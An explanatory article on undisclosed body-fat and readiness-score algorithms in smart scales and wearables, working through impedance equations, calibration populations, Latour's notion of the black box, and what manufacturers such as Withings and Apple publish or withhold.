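# Black-box algorithms in consumer health devices: undisclosed equations, unknown calibration populations and how outsiders investigate them

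## How does a scale or watch turn a sensor signal into a health number?

Most of the health numbers that consumer devices show are estimates. A smart scale shows body fat percentage beside weight, and a watch or ring shows sleep stages, calories burned and, on many models, a score for "readiness" or "recovery". The scale measures only weight and the body's resistance to a weak electric current, and its software estimates fat from those readings and a few facts the owner entered during set-up. Makers usually publish neither the formula nor a description of the people whose data were used to develop it. This makes the device a black box, meaning that users know the inputs and the output but not how the device gets from one to the other.

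All such devices process data in much the same stages. A sensor produces a signal, which researchers call raw data until the maker's software filters or interprets it. In a watch, for instance, filtering removes some of the disturbance that arm movement causes in the pulse signal. The software then combines the filtered signal with the user's profile (typically age, height and sex) in a prediction equation, a formula that uses what the device can measure to estimate what it cannot. In some devices, a machine-learning model with many more adjustable numbers replaces the equation. Finally, the app displays the result, often with no sign that it is an estimate rather than a direct reading such as weight. Albert and Delano (2021), in *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender*, examined a scale from the French company Withings and found no explicit reference to an algorithm anywhere in its app.

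### What the sensors measure

Altini (2024), in *Making Sense of Wearables Data*, distinguishes what watches and rings measure from what they estimate. An optical sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. That amount changes with every heartbeat as small blood vessels fill and empty, so the software can count beats. Altini calls pulse rate a measurement because the sensor is designed for that purpose and the method is established. A sleep laboratory identifies sleep stages from brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity, but most watches and rings record none of these. Instead, a model estimates the stages from movement, temperature, time of day and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats.

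The distinction is a little less sharp than the two words suggest. Even pulse rate has to be derived by software from a light signal, and it becomes less accurate when the wearer moves. But pulse rate follows fairly directly from the signal through a known physical relation, whereas sleep stages require a much less direct, statistical inference.

Only some estimates have a reference method, the laboratory measurement against which researchers fit or test an estimate. For calories it is indirect calorimetry, which calculates energy use from the gases a person breathes. For body fat it is commonly dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that separates fat, lean tissue and bone. Readiness has no reference method. It is a composite health score, a single number that the maker computes from several signals using weights it chooses, so no laboratory could show that a readiness of 71 should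 have been 64.

| Number on the screen | What the sensors register | Status | Reference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | Light returning from the skin | Measured | Electrocardiogram |
| Sleep stage | Pulse, movement, skin temperature | Estimated | Sleep-laboratory recording |
| Calories burned | Movement, pulse | Estimated | Indirect calorimetry |
| Body fat percentage | Weight, resistance to a current | Estimated | DXA, among others |
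| Readiness or recovery | Several of the above | Estimated | None |

Errors compound when one estimate feeds into another. A sleep-stage model uses a heart rate that already contains errors, and a readiness score may then use those sleep stages. Altini also criticises such scores for mixing the body's response with the user's behaviour. When a score drops, the user cannot tell whether heart rate variability fell or the algorithm is merely built on the assumption that a short night calls for more recovery.

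### From resistance to body fat

Body fat on a smart scale is the easiest of these estimates to follow, since the published versions of the calculation fit on one line. The scale uses bioelectrical impedance analysis (BIA), which estimates body composition from the body's opposition to a small electric current. The user stands barefoot on four metal electrodes, two under each foot. *The Theory and Fundamentals of Bioimpedance Analysis in Clinical Status Monitoring* (Khalil, Mohktar and Ibrahim, 2014) explains that one electrode under each foot carries the current and the other senses the voltage. Voltage divided by current gives the impedance, which has two components. Resistance comes from the body's water and the salts dissolved in it, and reactance comes from the cell membranes, which briefly store charge like a capacitor. Fat conducts poorly, so a low resistance for a given height suggests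 a lot of water, most of which is in tissue other than fat.

To get from there to a quantity of water, the textbook derivation pretends that the body is a uniform cylinder of length L and cross-sectional area A. The cylinder's material has a resistivity ρ, a measure of how strongly it opposes current whatever its shape. A longer cylinder resists more and a thicker one less:

R = ρL / A

Multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by L. The bottom becomes A × L, which is the cylinder's volume V:

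R = ρL² / V, and therefore V = ρL² / R

(Albert and Delano call ρ the conductivity when they introduce it and the resistivity further on. The second is correct; conductivity is the inverse.)

The model treats V as the volume of all the water in the body. Fat-free mass, meaning everything in the body except fat, is about 73% water in healthy adults, so dividing the mass of the water by 0.73 gives the fat-free mass. Subtracting that from body weight gives the fat mass. Suppose the formula yields 36.5 litres of water for someone who weighs 70 kg. A litre of water weighs about a kilogram, so the fat-free mass is 36.5 / 0.73 = 50 kg, the fat mass is 20 kg and the body fat percentage is 28.6%. *How Do Our Smart Scales Measure Body Fat?* (Felber, 2018), an explainer on the Withings website, describes the same sequence, from current to water to fat-free mass to fat "by difference", but gives no equation.

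The scale does not measure fat directly. It subtracts fat-free mass from body weight, so any error in the water estimate or in the 73% becomes an error in the fat figure. Kyle, Bosaeus and colleagues (2004), in *Bioelectrical impedance analysis*, a review for the European clinical nutrition society ESPEN, give the water content of fat-free mass as 80% in newborns, 75% in ten-year-olds and 73% in healthy adults. If the 70 kg person's true figure were 75%, the same 36.5 litres would mean 48.7 kg of fat-free mass and 30.5% body fat, about two points more. Albert and Delano take the 73% as a share of volume, so their version also needs a fixed, assumed density of fat-free tissue to convert litres into kilograms. Campa, Coratella and colleagues (2024), in *High-standard predictive equations for estimating body composition using bioelectrical impedance analysis*, reject deriving fat-free mass from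 a constant water share or a constant density, now that laboratories can measure the components separately.

The cylinder is a worse approximation than the 73%. Arms and legs are long and thin, the trunk is short and thick, and the current passes through them in turn. According to the 2004 review, the trunk can hold half of the body's mass yet contribute as little as a tenth of its impedance on the usual path from hand to foot. The reading therefore depends mostly on the limbs. If the total is 500 ohms, with 50 in the trunk, a 10% increase in the trunk's conducting cross-section lowers the total to about 495 ohms, while the same increase in the limbs lowers it to about 459. Khalil and colleagues report a correction factor of 4.3, computed from average adult anatomy, for treating the body as five cylinders (two arms, two legs and a trunk) instead of one. Without that correction, the one-cylinder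 formula using a person's full height would understate the volume more than fourfold.

### Why the makers of equations turned to regression

Correcting the physics would require a shape factor for each person and a resistivity for each tissue, which nobody can collect from a person standing on a scale. Researchers instead kept only the ratio of length squared to resistance from the derivation, replaced conductor length with body height because height is easier to measure, and estimated the rest from data.

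To derive the formula, researchers recruit a group of people and measure each person's fat-free mass with a reference method, along with their resistance, height and weight. They then run a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the multipliers for these inputs that bring the formula's output as close as possible to the reference values across the group. This group is the calibration population, and the multipliers reflect its typical limb proportions, hydration and relation between weight and muscle. Kyle and colleagues note that the equations published before 1987 used only height squared over resistance. Later ones added weight, age, sex, reactance and sometimes body measurements such as thigh circumference to improve prediction.

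A well-known example comes from Geneva. Kyle (2001), in *Single prediction equation for bioelectrical impedance analysis in adults aged 20-94 years*, fitted the following to DXA scans of 343 healthy white adults:

FFM = −4.104 + 0.518 × H²/R + 0.231 × weight + 0.130 × reactance + 4.229 × sex

FFM is fat-free mass in kilograms, H is height in centimetres, weight is in kilograms, resistance and reactance are in ohms, and sex is 1 for men and 0 for women. Either the negative constant or the weight term is enough to show that the equation is no longer a law of physics. If weight rises by 10 kg and the electrical readings stay the same, the equation adds 2.3 kg of fat-free mass, whatever the extra weight consists of, because heavier people in the calibration population tended to have more lean tissue.

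Take a person 170 cm tall who weighs 70 kg, with a resistance of 500 ohms and a reactance of 50 ohms. Height squared over resistance is 28,900 / 500 = 57.8. Entered as a woman, the person gets

−4.1 + 29.9 + 16.2 + 6.5 = 48.5 kg of fat-free mass,

which leaves 21.5 kg of fat, or 30.7% of body weight. Entered as a man, the same person gets another 4.2 kg of fat-free mass, 52.7 kg in all, and a body fat percentage of 24.7%. The body and the electrical readings have not changed. For the body itself to produce the same shift, its resistance would have to fall from 500 to about 438 ohms. Ordinary variation within a day is far smaller: the 2004 review puts it at 1–2%, and a 2% change in this person's resistance moves the result by about 0.8 percentage points, against six for the sex entry.

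Sex is a proxy variable here, an input that stands in for something relevant that the device does not measure. Men in the calibration population had, on average, 4.229 kg more fat-free mass than women with the same height, weight and electrical readings. Albert and Delano point out that being male at birth does not itself lower a person's fat. Testosterone, for example, adds muscle and changes where fat goes, and diet may also differ between men and women. The equation includes none of these factors, only a 1 or a 0 for sex. In other equations, age is a proxy for the gradual loss of lean tissue. Kyle's equation has no age term and relies instead on reactance, which the 2001 paper describes as apparently essential when a population varies widely in age or body mass.

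The 30.7% comes from Kyle's equation, which has a standard error of 1.72 kg, or about 2.5 percentage points of body fat for a 70 kg person. That error describes the scatter around DXA among the people who supplied the data. It doesn't show how accurate the equation is for anyone else. Reference methods such as DXA are also indirect, as Dupertuis, Jimaja and colleagues (2025) remind clinicians in *Bioelectrical impedance analysis instruments*.

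The choice of equation matters as well. The 2004 review lists dozens, and two of them, by Deurenberg and by Sun, can take the same imaginary person:

| Equation | Body fat if entered as a woman | Body fat if entered as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| Sun | 27.9% | 24.5% |
| Deurenberg, with age entered as 40 | 32.4% | 25.9% |

For a woman, the three equations' results span 4.5 percentage points, and changing the sex entry shifts the result by 3.4 to 6.5 points, depending on the equation. Deurenberg's equation also has an age term. Raising the age from 20 to 70, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the woman's estimated body fat from 28.8% to 37.8%. The three equations are all respectable and published, but they were developed with different groups of people, different reference methods and, in Kyle's case, a different make of analyser. Someone who sees only the final percentage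 cannot tell which of them, if any, a product's equation resembles.

None of the three should be used unchanged in a bathroom scale, though. Genton, Mareschal and colleagues (2019), in *An Increase in Fat Mass Index Predicts a Deterioration of Running Speed*, describe how the Geneva group applies Kyle's formula. The person lies on their back, and a trained member of staff places four electrodes on the right hand, wrist, ankle and foot, so the current crosses an arm, the trunk and a leg. On an ordinary scale the person stands, and the current goes up one leg and down the other. This gives a different resistance, and there is no reason to expect the multiplier 0.518 to be right for it. Campa and colleagues warn that equations are not interchangeable between electrode layouts. Their review found 106 published equations that met its standards, none of them for the leg-to-leg layout. A scale maker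 needs an equation fitted to leg-to-leg readings, which in practice usually means a private one. According to Dupertuis and colleagues, leg-to-leg devices also tend to miss or understate excess fat around the abdomen.

Some newer scales take more electrical readings. Withings' *Body Scan vs DEXA* presents a model with eight electrodes, four of them in a handle, that uses frequencies up to 250 kHz. According to Withings, traditional scales "must rely on estimation formulas", whereas this one measures body water directly. Using several frequencies does provide information about the water inside and outside cells, because low-frequency current flows around cells and high-frequency current passes through them. But the measurement is not direct, because converting impedances to litres still requires either a fitted equation or a model of how cells and fluid mix, and Kyle and colleagues describe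 the published resistivity values for such models as widely discrepant. Withings itself credits algorithms trained on millions of its own data points. The body fat figure is still an estimate, though the scale takes more measurements than earlier ones did.

### What a maker could disclose

The arithmetic above was possible because Kyle published the equation and said whose measurements it came from. The maker of a commercial device could disclose the inputs, the equation, the calibration population, the test results and the version history.

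Albert and Delano listed what Withings asked its users: gender, height, age and whether they were athletes. A question on the set-up screen does not prove that the body fat formula uses the answer, or show how much weight the answer gets. Only the equation, or the trained model where there is no equation, would show that. Access to raw data would be a partial substitute, since anyone with the resistance and reactance can apply an equation of their own choosing. *Agreement of Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis Prediction Equations with Dual-Energy X-Ray Absorptiometry*, a study of older women in strength training, applied Kyle's equation and seven others to one set of hand-and-foot readings.

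A useful description of the calibration population would give the number of people and their ages, sex, ancestry and health. It would also give the reference method and the electrode layout, because the multipliers depend on those just as much. Test results are more informative when they come from people whose data were not used to fit the equation. Kyle therefore used double cross-validation, where researchers split the group in two, fit an equation to each half and test it on the other half. The final equation was then fitted to everyone's data.

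Version history is the easiest of the five to overlook. Campa and colleagues note that companies can change the equations in their software without notifying users, and Altini notes that readiness and recovery scores may also shift with a software update. If someone's body fat reading drops two points overnight, they may have lost water or stood differently on the electrodes, or the maker may have changed a coefficient. Without a dated record of changes, the scale's owner can't rule out a changed coefficient.

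## What does it mean to call such an algorithm a black box?

The owner whose reading has just dropped two points knows what went into the scale and what came out, but has to guess what happened in between. Engineers called such a system a black box long before smart scales existed. The term came from electrical engineering, according to Smith's *Against The Black Box*. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early writer on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, gave the black box a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. Ashby treated it as a problem to solve. An experimenter acts on the box, for example by prodding it or shining a light on it, records how it responds, and tries to work out what is inside.

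Engineers also draw black boxes on purpose. When a piece of machinery is too complicated to show in full, they draw an empty rectangle in its place and label the inputs and outputs, so they can work on the rest of the diagram. The engineer could look inside but doesn't need to, whereas Ashby's experimenter wants to look inside and can't. A smart scale can be called a black box in either sense, the engineer's for a contented owner and the experimenter's for a sceptical researcher.

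### Latour's box has a history in it

Bruno Latour, a French philosopher who studied scientists at work, broadened the engineering term "black box". *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) opens with a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris who switches on an Eclipse minicomputer one morning in October 1985 and brings up a picture of the DNA double helix, with no trouble from either. The book then goes back to 1980, when the Eclipse was a mess of cables and its engineers didn't know whether the firm making a crucial chip could deliver, and to 1951, when James Watson and Francis Crick couldn't yet say whether DNA had two strands or three. By 1985, only the inputs and outputs matter to the person using either one, however complex its workings or bitter its history. Latour's black box therefore contains both a mechanism and the arguments people had while making it, which nobody has to repeat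 once the box is closed.

The double helix shows how a scientific claim becomes a black box. One of Watson's schemes for pairing DNA's chemical bases used forms from textbooks, and it failed when Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shared the office, pointed out that the textbooks had them wrong. Linus Pauling, whom Latour calls the best chemist in the world, proposed a three-stranded structure that broke basic rules of chemistry. Once Watson and Crick had a model that withstood Donohue's criticism, they still had to convince the head of their laboratory, Pauling, the referees of *Nature*, and Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin, who had the X-ray pictures.

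Latour traces the double helix through the sentences people wrote about it. At first they named the discoverers, as in "Watson and Crick have shown that DNA is a double helix." Later they dropped the names and wrote "DNA is a double helix." The statement then became a premise for others, such as "since DNA is a double helix, we can see how genes copy themselves." Eventually people stop writing the fact down at all, just as, Latour notes, nobody cites Lavoisier when writing H₂O. In the last stage Latour describes, the fact is built into an instrument.

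A prediction equation can lose the details of its origin in the same way. In 2001, Kyle's equation was a claim about 343 adults in Geneva. Twenty years later, Albert and Delano reprinted it as an example, citing the paper and mentioning DXA but not the 343 adults. If a manufacturer then built the equation into a product, the citation would be lost too, and the owner would see only the result, 30.7%.

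By the time the double helix reached the textbooks, the people best placed to refute it had tried. A body fat formula can skip that scrutiny, because its maker can fit a regression privately and put the result straight on a device's screen. Users can't tell from the displayed figure whether the maker tested the formula thoroughly or hardly at all.

Latour also noticed that the wording around a claim leads readers either to build on it or to question how it was produced. One example in *Science in Action* concerns Andrew Schally, who had announced the structure of a hormone that triggers growth. "Now that Schally has discovered the structure" leads readers to think about hospital trials for dwarfism, while "Schally has claimed for years to have the structure" leads them to ask whether his laboratory sample was contaminated with haemoglobin. On the Withings scale, Albert and Delano found a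 small bar that placed both of them above the "normal range". Such a bar encourages owners to eat less or exercise more. The app didn't mention an algorithm, so nothing prompted Albert and Delano to question how the result was produced.

In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) described technical work as "made invisible by its own success". His example is an overhead projector, which nobody thinks about during a lecture until it breaks down. Repairers then gather round and attend to its separate parts, the lenses and the bulb, each of which is a smaller black box. Latour calls the process reversible, because a device opened by a breakdown becomes a black box again once it is repaired.

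A smart scale's errors are less likely to expose its inner workings than a projector's breakdown, which leaves the wall dark. A wrong body fat percentage looks just like a right one, so if the formula is off by eight percentage points for someone, the scale still seems to that person to work perfectly. This apparent success can hide how the scale calculates the number even when the number is wrong.

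### Whose definition is it?

Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano investigated their black box in another way. Albert, a lawyer who is nonbinary, wanted to try Delano's scale, but the set-up screen required a choice between two pictures labelled as gender, a figure in trousers and a figure in a skirt. Albert told Delano to pick one and not say which. The numbers looked wrong to Albert. Over breakfast the next day, Delano, an engineer whose research uses bioimpedance, mentioned that the scale's percentage reading was an estimate from an equation, which Albert hadn't known.

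In the paper that came out of this, they write that an algorithm is a black box when a statement appears as raw fact "without any reference to its genesis or even its author". They attribute the words to Latour, but the sentence is Graham Harman's, from page 37 of *Prince of Networks* (2009), a philosophical study of Latour, and the paper's reference list points to Harman's book. Harman was summing up the double helix story. In the nearest wording in *Science in Action*, Latour describes a flat statement of the structure of Schally's hormone as "devoid of any trace of ownership, construction, time and place".

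The slip does little harm, because Harman's sentence is a fair summary of Latour and suits a body fat reading well. Nobody can tell from "28.6%" who devised the equation or whose measurements its coefficients came from. The sentence suits the algorithm less well, because Harman was writing about a *statement*, and Albert and Delano made an algorithm the subject. On a scale, the statement is the percentage on the screen, and the algorithm is part of its missing genesis.

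The comparison with DNA fails when someone wants to trace a claim to its source. A student who doubts the double helix can find the original papers in a library and read the objections people raised at the time. Outsiders can trace the 28.6% figure only as far as the manufacturer, because Withings discloses neither its equations nor the populations behind them.

### Four meanings that come apart

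Companies keep these algorithms secret deliberately, whereas Latour described a gradual forgetting. The best-known book about the commercial kind of black box is *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the law professor Frank Pasquale. It is mostly about finance and Silicon Valley, and about code protected by what Pasquale calls "legal and real secrecy". A confidentiality agreement is an example of legal secrecy, and a password is an example of real secrecy. Pasquale also likes the term "black box" because it can mean either an aeroplane's recorder or a system whose workings outsiders can't see. A connected scale fits both meanings, because it logs its owner's weight every morning but doesn't let the owner inspect the calculation.

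*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since reading code is a specialist skill even when the code is available. The third comes with machine learning, where training adjusts so many numbers in a model that even an expert can't follow how it reaches a result. Burrell separated the three because they call for different remedies. None of them is what Latour meant by a black box. Someone could have the code, the skill to read it and a model simple enough to follow, and still not know whose measurements were used to build it.

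That makes four meanings: hidden origin, commercial secrecy, a user's lack of technical knowledge, and a model too complex for anyone to read. Albert and Delano run some of them together. Within one paragraph they go from Harman's sentence to the unreleased equations, and then to a line citing Pasquale, that we can't thoroughly investigate something about which nothing is known. ("Nothing" is too strong, and their own next step shows it. The Withings set-up never asks about ethnicity, so they could rule out an equation that adjusts for the user's answer.)

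Their breakfast shows the difference between two of the meanings. Delano's explanation made up for Albert's lack of technical knowledge in a few minutes, but the equation was still secret. Delano could have understood it at a glance but had no more access to it than Albert did.

Secrecy is also distinct from complexity. Kyle's equation has four terms and a constant. If a manufacturer used a private formula of the same form, it would be secret but very simple, and publishing five numbers would fully reveal the arithmetic.

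A neural network passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums. Even a small one, with five inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, has 4,609 adjustable numbers. A company could publish all of them, along with a full description of the people whose data trained the network, and a reader still couldn't tell from them what the sex entry does. In Kyle's equation, entering "man" adds the same 4.2 kg for everybody. In the network it might add three kilograms for one person and six for another, depending on everything else they entered, and none of the 4,609 numbers gives that effect by itself. But anyone could easily test the published network by running it on an imaginary person, entered once as a man and once as a woman, and taking the difference.

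Publishing an equation does not by itself reveal its calibration population. A reader cannot tell from −4.104 and 0.518 who the 343 adults were.

| Case | Origin stated? | Secret? | Could an expert read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle's equation in the 2001 paper | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kyle's equation copied without its population | No | No | Yes |
| A manufacturer's private four-term regression | No | Yes | Yes, given a copy |
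| A published neural network with a full account of its data | Yes | No | No |

Most laypeople would need help understanding any of these models. With a commercial scale, even an expert can't tell how complex the model is, because the company keeps it secret. When Withings credits algorithms trained on millions of data points, it could be describing a neural network or a regression fitted to data from an unusually large number of people.

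### Isn't every useful instrument a black box?

People can accept a device without knowing how it works. Hardly anybody who takes a temperature knows how a digital thermometer arrives at it. Harman writes that, in a sense, "all human activity aims to create black boxes". Aircraft makers want a jet whose parts they can rely on, and nobody would bother with a doctorate if a panel of experts reviewed the thesis again every month. Latour similarly argues that a programmer in Paris can't re-examine the structure of DNA before starting work and shouldn't try. Neither writer uses the term as a criticism, so anyone who criticizes a smart scale for being a black box needs to explain what is wrong with this particular one.

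The objection is right about daily use. People step on a scale to get a number, and few of them want a regression equation with it. Not having the equation becomes a problem when somebody doubts the number.

The same scale's weight reading is also a black box. Sensors deform slightly under the load, a chip converts the change into kilograms, and few owners could explain either step. But an owner who doubts the weight can check it with a 10 kg dumbbell or a neighbour's scale. Checking the body fat figure requires something like a DXA scan, and checking the formula behind it requires access to the formula.

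In his book, Latour invented the Dissenter, an outsider who refuses to believe a sentence in a technical paper and traces it back as far as possible. In an episode that Harman retells at length, the sentence concerns endorphin, one of the body's own opiates, and a drug that reverses its effect. The Professor responsible for the paper shows the Dissenter a trace on graph paper that drops when endorphin is added and recovers when the drug is added. The trace records the twitching of a strip of guinea pig gut in a glass chamber. The Dissenter asks whether somebody could have confused the syringes, and the Professor lets the Dissenter do the injections. Asked whether the labels on the vials could be wrong, the Professor fetches the logbook with the code numbers. The Dissenter then wants to see the endorphin itself, so the Professor shows the Dissenter a room full of glass columns in which the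 liquid slowly separates, followed by the optical test that identifies what comes out. Further doubt would mean disputing Newton's optics, and the Dissenter goes home.

Latour's account of black boxes is about the cost of opening them. Every box in the laboratory can be opened, but behind it is another that is more expensive to open, until the Dissenter needs guinea pigs, technicians and a laboratory to put them in. The Dissenter could be right and still run out of money, so the process favours whoever already owns the equipment.

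It also relies on very few people. Latour's rough guess, which Harman repeats, is that nine in ten readers of a scientific paper give up on it, most of the rest accept it, and about one in a hundred tries to reproduce the work. Everyone else can reasonably leave the black box closed as long as that one reader is free to open it.

Someone who doubts a body fat reading of 28.6% might ask which equation produced it and whose measurements were used to derive the coefficients. If the equation were Kyle's, which is published, they could find both answers in a library and then test the equation with a DXA scanner and some volunteers. With a proprietary scale, they can see only the reading. They could still scan volunteers and compare the results with the scale's readings. This would show how far off the scale was for those volunteers, but it wouldn't reveal the equation or the people whose data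 it was based on.

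## What do manufacturers publish, and what do they keep back?

When Albert and Delano examined a Withings scale in 2021, they could list four inputs from the set-up questions but found no equation and no description of the calibration population. Advertisements called the feature "body composition", and the technical specifications listed "Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis" and some units. Albert wrote that anyone who didn't know how the technology works could easily conclude that the scale "just magically knows" the percentage.

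Withings has published more since then, but its pages give owners different information. In the explainer that the company last edited in October 2025, Felber uses the word "estimate" for the step from body water to fat-free mass, but also calls every Withings scale "highly accurate" and doesn't mention the profile questions. On its page about the Body Scan, the model with eight electrodes, Withings claims that the scale "does not merely provide an estimate". Google, which owns Fitbit, tells owners of the Fitbit Aria 2 scale that their body fat percentage is estimated.

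### Inputs

Withings' fullest account covers a scale for clinics. *The Science Behind Body Pro 2* lists lower-body impedance, weight, height, age, gender and "athletic profile", and gives the current's two frequencies, 6.25 and 50 kHz. For home scales, Withings' *Body composition data is inaccurate* tells owners with odd readings to check their height, gender, age and athlete setting, the same four facts as in 2021. It also restricts body composition to people aged 18 or over. Withings doesn't explain the age limit, but it may have fitted its equations to adults.

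The clinic page also gives a different order of calculation from Felber's explainer. Felber starts with body water and derives fat-free mass from it. In the Body Pro 2, Withings calculates fat-free mass from the impedance and uses "other independent regressions" for water and bone. Both accounts may be right for their own models. But if water and fat-free mass come from separate regressions, the scale's water figure needn't be 73% of its fat-free mass figure, so an owner can't use that constant to check the scale.

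Makers of watches and rings are about as open with their inputs. In early 2025, ten major manufacturers offered 14 composite health scores between them:

- Fitbit's Daily Readiness
- Garmin's Body Battery and Training Readiness
- Oura's Readiness and Resilience
- WHOOP's Recovery, Strain and Stress Monitor
- Polar's Nightly Recharge
- Samsung's Energy Score
- Suunto's Body Resources
- Ultrahuman's Dynamic Recovery
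- Coros's Daily Stress
- Withings' Health Improvement Score

This count of 14 includes only scores that combine several signals into a measure of general health, recovery or readiness. It leaves out scores with no public documentation, so it probably makes the market look more open than it is.

Heart rate and heart rate variability each go into 12 of the 14 scores, resting heart rate into 11, and physical activity and sleep duration into 10 each. Eight scores use some measure of sleep quality, four use body temperature and two use breathing rate. Scores with nearly the same name can use different inputs. Fitbit's readiness score combines sleep, heart rate variability and resting heart rate. Garmin's also uses recent training load, and Oura's uses body temperature.

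Even when manufacturers use the same input, they can measure it differently. Most of these makers calculate heart rate variability as the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. Suppose four successive gaps between heartbeats last 1,000, 1,040, 1,010 and 1,030 milliseconds. They differ by 40, −30 and 20 milliseconds. Squaring those differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives an RMSSD of about 31 milliseconds. The makers apply this formula to different parts of the day or night, and they also define resting heart rate differently.

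| Maker | Heart rate variability comes from | Resting heart rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit | The longest sleep of over 3 hours in the past 24 | Sleep, or waking periods without steps |
| Garmin | The whole sleep, in 5-minute windows | The lowest 30-minute average in 24 hours |
| Oura | The mean of all 5-minute samples during sleep | Average and lowest values during sleep |
| Polar | 4 hours, starting 30 minutes after sleep begins | The same 4 hours |
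| WHOOP | Sleep, weighted towards the last period of deep sleep | The same |
| Suunto | The whole sleep | The lowest value during sleep, or the user's own entry |
| Ultrahuman | Sleep, leaving out periods of movement | Sleep, without further detail |
| Coros | A reading the user takes between 4 and 10 a.m. | The lowest value during sleep, or the user's own entry |
| Samsung | Continuous monitoring, method unspecified | Inactive periods, method unspecified |
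| Withings | Not measured as of January 2025 | Average during sleep, or a manual reading |

If someone sleeps for eight hours and their RMSSD is 40 milliseconds in the first two hours, then 50, 60 and 70 in the following two-hour blocks, Oura's definition gives an average of 55. Polar's definition, which covers the four hours starting half an hour after sleep begins, gives 47.5. Neither device is wrong, and a wearer who owned both could find the reason for the difference in the published definitions.

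### Equations

None of the ten makers publishes the formula for its score in its white papers, patents, manuals or app. Several do rank the inputs by importance. Fitbit emphasises heart rate variability and sleep over resting heart rate, and Polar puts signals from the heart and breathing ahead of sleep.

Readers who know only the order of importance of a score's inputs can't work out how much each one affects the score. An imaginary score might be a weighted average of heart rate variability, sleep and resting heart rate, each already on a scale of 0 to 100. Weights of 40%, 35% and 25% put the three in that order, and so do weights of 80%, 15% and 5%. If a bad night lowers the sleep component from 80 to 40, the score drops by 14 points with the first set of weights and by 6 with the second.

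WHOOP's Recovery score comes closest to having a public weight, since heart rate variability reportedly accounts for about 85% of it. This suggests that a short night changes the score mostly through its effect on the heart, and only a little through the lost hours of sleep. Outsiders still can't calculate the score, because WHOOP compares each reading with the wearer's own baseline and hasn't published the rule that converts a drop of, say, ten milliseconds into percentage points.

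Manufacturers publish the cut-offs they use to sort scores into categories. A score of 66 is "high" on Fitbit, "moderate" on Garmin's Training Readiness, "fair" on Oura and yellow, the middle colour, on WHOOP. But users can't look up how each company calculates the score.

Apple goes a little further with its sleep score. It names the factors (sleep duration, consistency of bedtime, how often the wearer wakes and time in each sleep stage) and promises to show users how it calculates the score. Users can work out from the calculation why last night's score fell, but not why Apple weighted the factors as it did.

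Withings keeps its body fat equations private but reveals that it has at least two. According to Withings' *Why is there an Athlete mode*, the setting switches to "an alternate algorithm" that shows less fat and more muscle. The company suggests it for people who exercise for more than eight hours a week and have a resting heart rate below 60. Someone who goes from seven and a half hours of training to eight and a half could therefore qualify for a different formula with hardly any physical change. Withings also advises anyone who has had a DXA scan to try both modes and keep whichever matches the scan better. This is sensible advice for the few owners who have had a scan, but it leaves them to choose between equations they can't see.

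Printing them would not take much room. BLE Scale Sync's *Body Composition*, the documentation for an open-source program that reads Bluetooth scales, gives its formula in one line:

lean body mass = c1 × (height² / impedance) + c2 × weight + c3 × age + c4

A short table gives the three multipliers and the constant c4, which vary by gender and athlete status. For men, the multipliers are 0.503, 0.165 and −0.158, and the constant is 17.8. Nothing shows that Withings uses the same form, but if its athlete mode works similarly, the "alternate algorithm" could be the same equation with four different numbers.

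### Calibration populations

Withings says that its algorithms learn from over 750 million body composition measurements, collected over the years from its customers' scales. That figure doesn't identify a calibration population for body fat, because fitting an equation for fat requires people whose fat has also been measured by another method. A customer's reading contains an impedance, a weight and the scale's own estimate of fat. A model trained only on such readings could reproduce the old estimates or smooth out noise, but it couldn't reveal that the old estimates were wrong. Withings doesn't say how many people with both a Withings reading and a reference measurement it used for fitting, or who they were.

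Apple describes a calibration population in detail in *Estimating Sleep Stages from Apple Watch* (Apple, 2025). It developed its sleep-stage model on 1,171 nights of recordings from 858 adults. Their average age was 49, half were women, and their average body mass index was 29.7, close to the usual threshold for obesity. About 75% described themselves as White, 21% as Black, 5% as Hispanic and 2% as Asian. Some had sleep disorders, and 15% of the nights showed moderate or severe sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens. The reference sleep stages came mostly from technicians who scored overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals, three-quarters of which were made in a laboratory.

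These details let a reader raise specific doubts, whereas Withings owners lack the information to do the same. Two per cent of 858 is about 17 people, so Apple had little data to show whether sleep or movement differed among Asian users. Apple also does not state which countries the volunteers came from or how it recruited them.

The same paper states that the Apple Watch's sleep-stage model uses the accelerometer (the motion sensor) and not the optical pulse sensor, which readers couldn't have learned from the hardware alone. The accelerometer is sensitive enough to pick up the small wrist movements that accompany breathing. Apple doesn't describe the model itself, so although an expert can learn a good deal about the people whose sleep data trained it, they can learn almost nothing about how it labels 30 seconds of movement as REM sleep.

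Apple's other papers vary in how much detail they give. Its September 2025 paper on hypertension notifications, a feature that regulators review as a medical device, includes a diagram of the processing steps. The watch filters the pulse and motion signals, extracts features, estimates a risk, averages it over 30 days and compares the result with a threshold. Apple (2025) reports seven development studies and lists skin tone among the characteristics of the participants. A passage that Good Morning America quoted from Apple's white paper on blood oxygen is vaguer. The company wrote that its subjects "included a wide range of skin types and tones", which doesn't show how many had dark skin.

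### Tests

Albert and Delano reviewed the studies that Withings listed for researchers and found only one that had tested the scales' body composition readings. Withings now describes two more of its own. A study's choice of participants and of comparison limits what its result can mean. The later section on laboratory testing covers how well these devices performed.

For the Body Pro 2, Withings recruited 61 adults, 52% of them men, all Caucasian and none of them athletes. It compared the scale with a Tanita MC780, a more elaborate scale with medical approval. The Tanita also uses bioelectrical impedance, so the two may agree because both are right or because they share the same errors. The Tanita is also a black box. In the forum thread *Impedance algorthim for body fat measuremets*, a data analyst at UK Biobank, a very large British health study, explains that the study's Tanita device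 calculates body fat internally with Tanita's proprietary equations.

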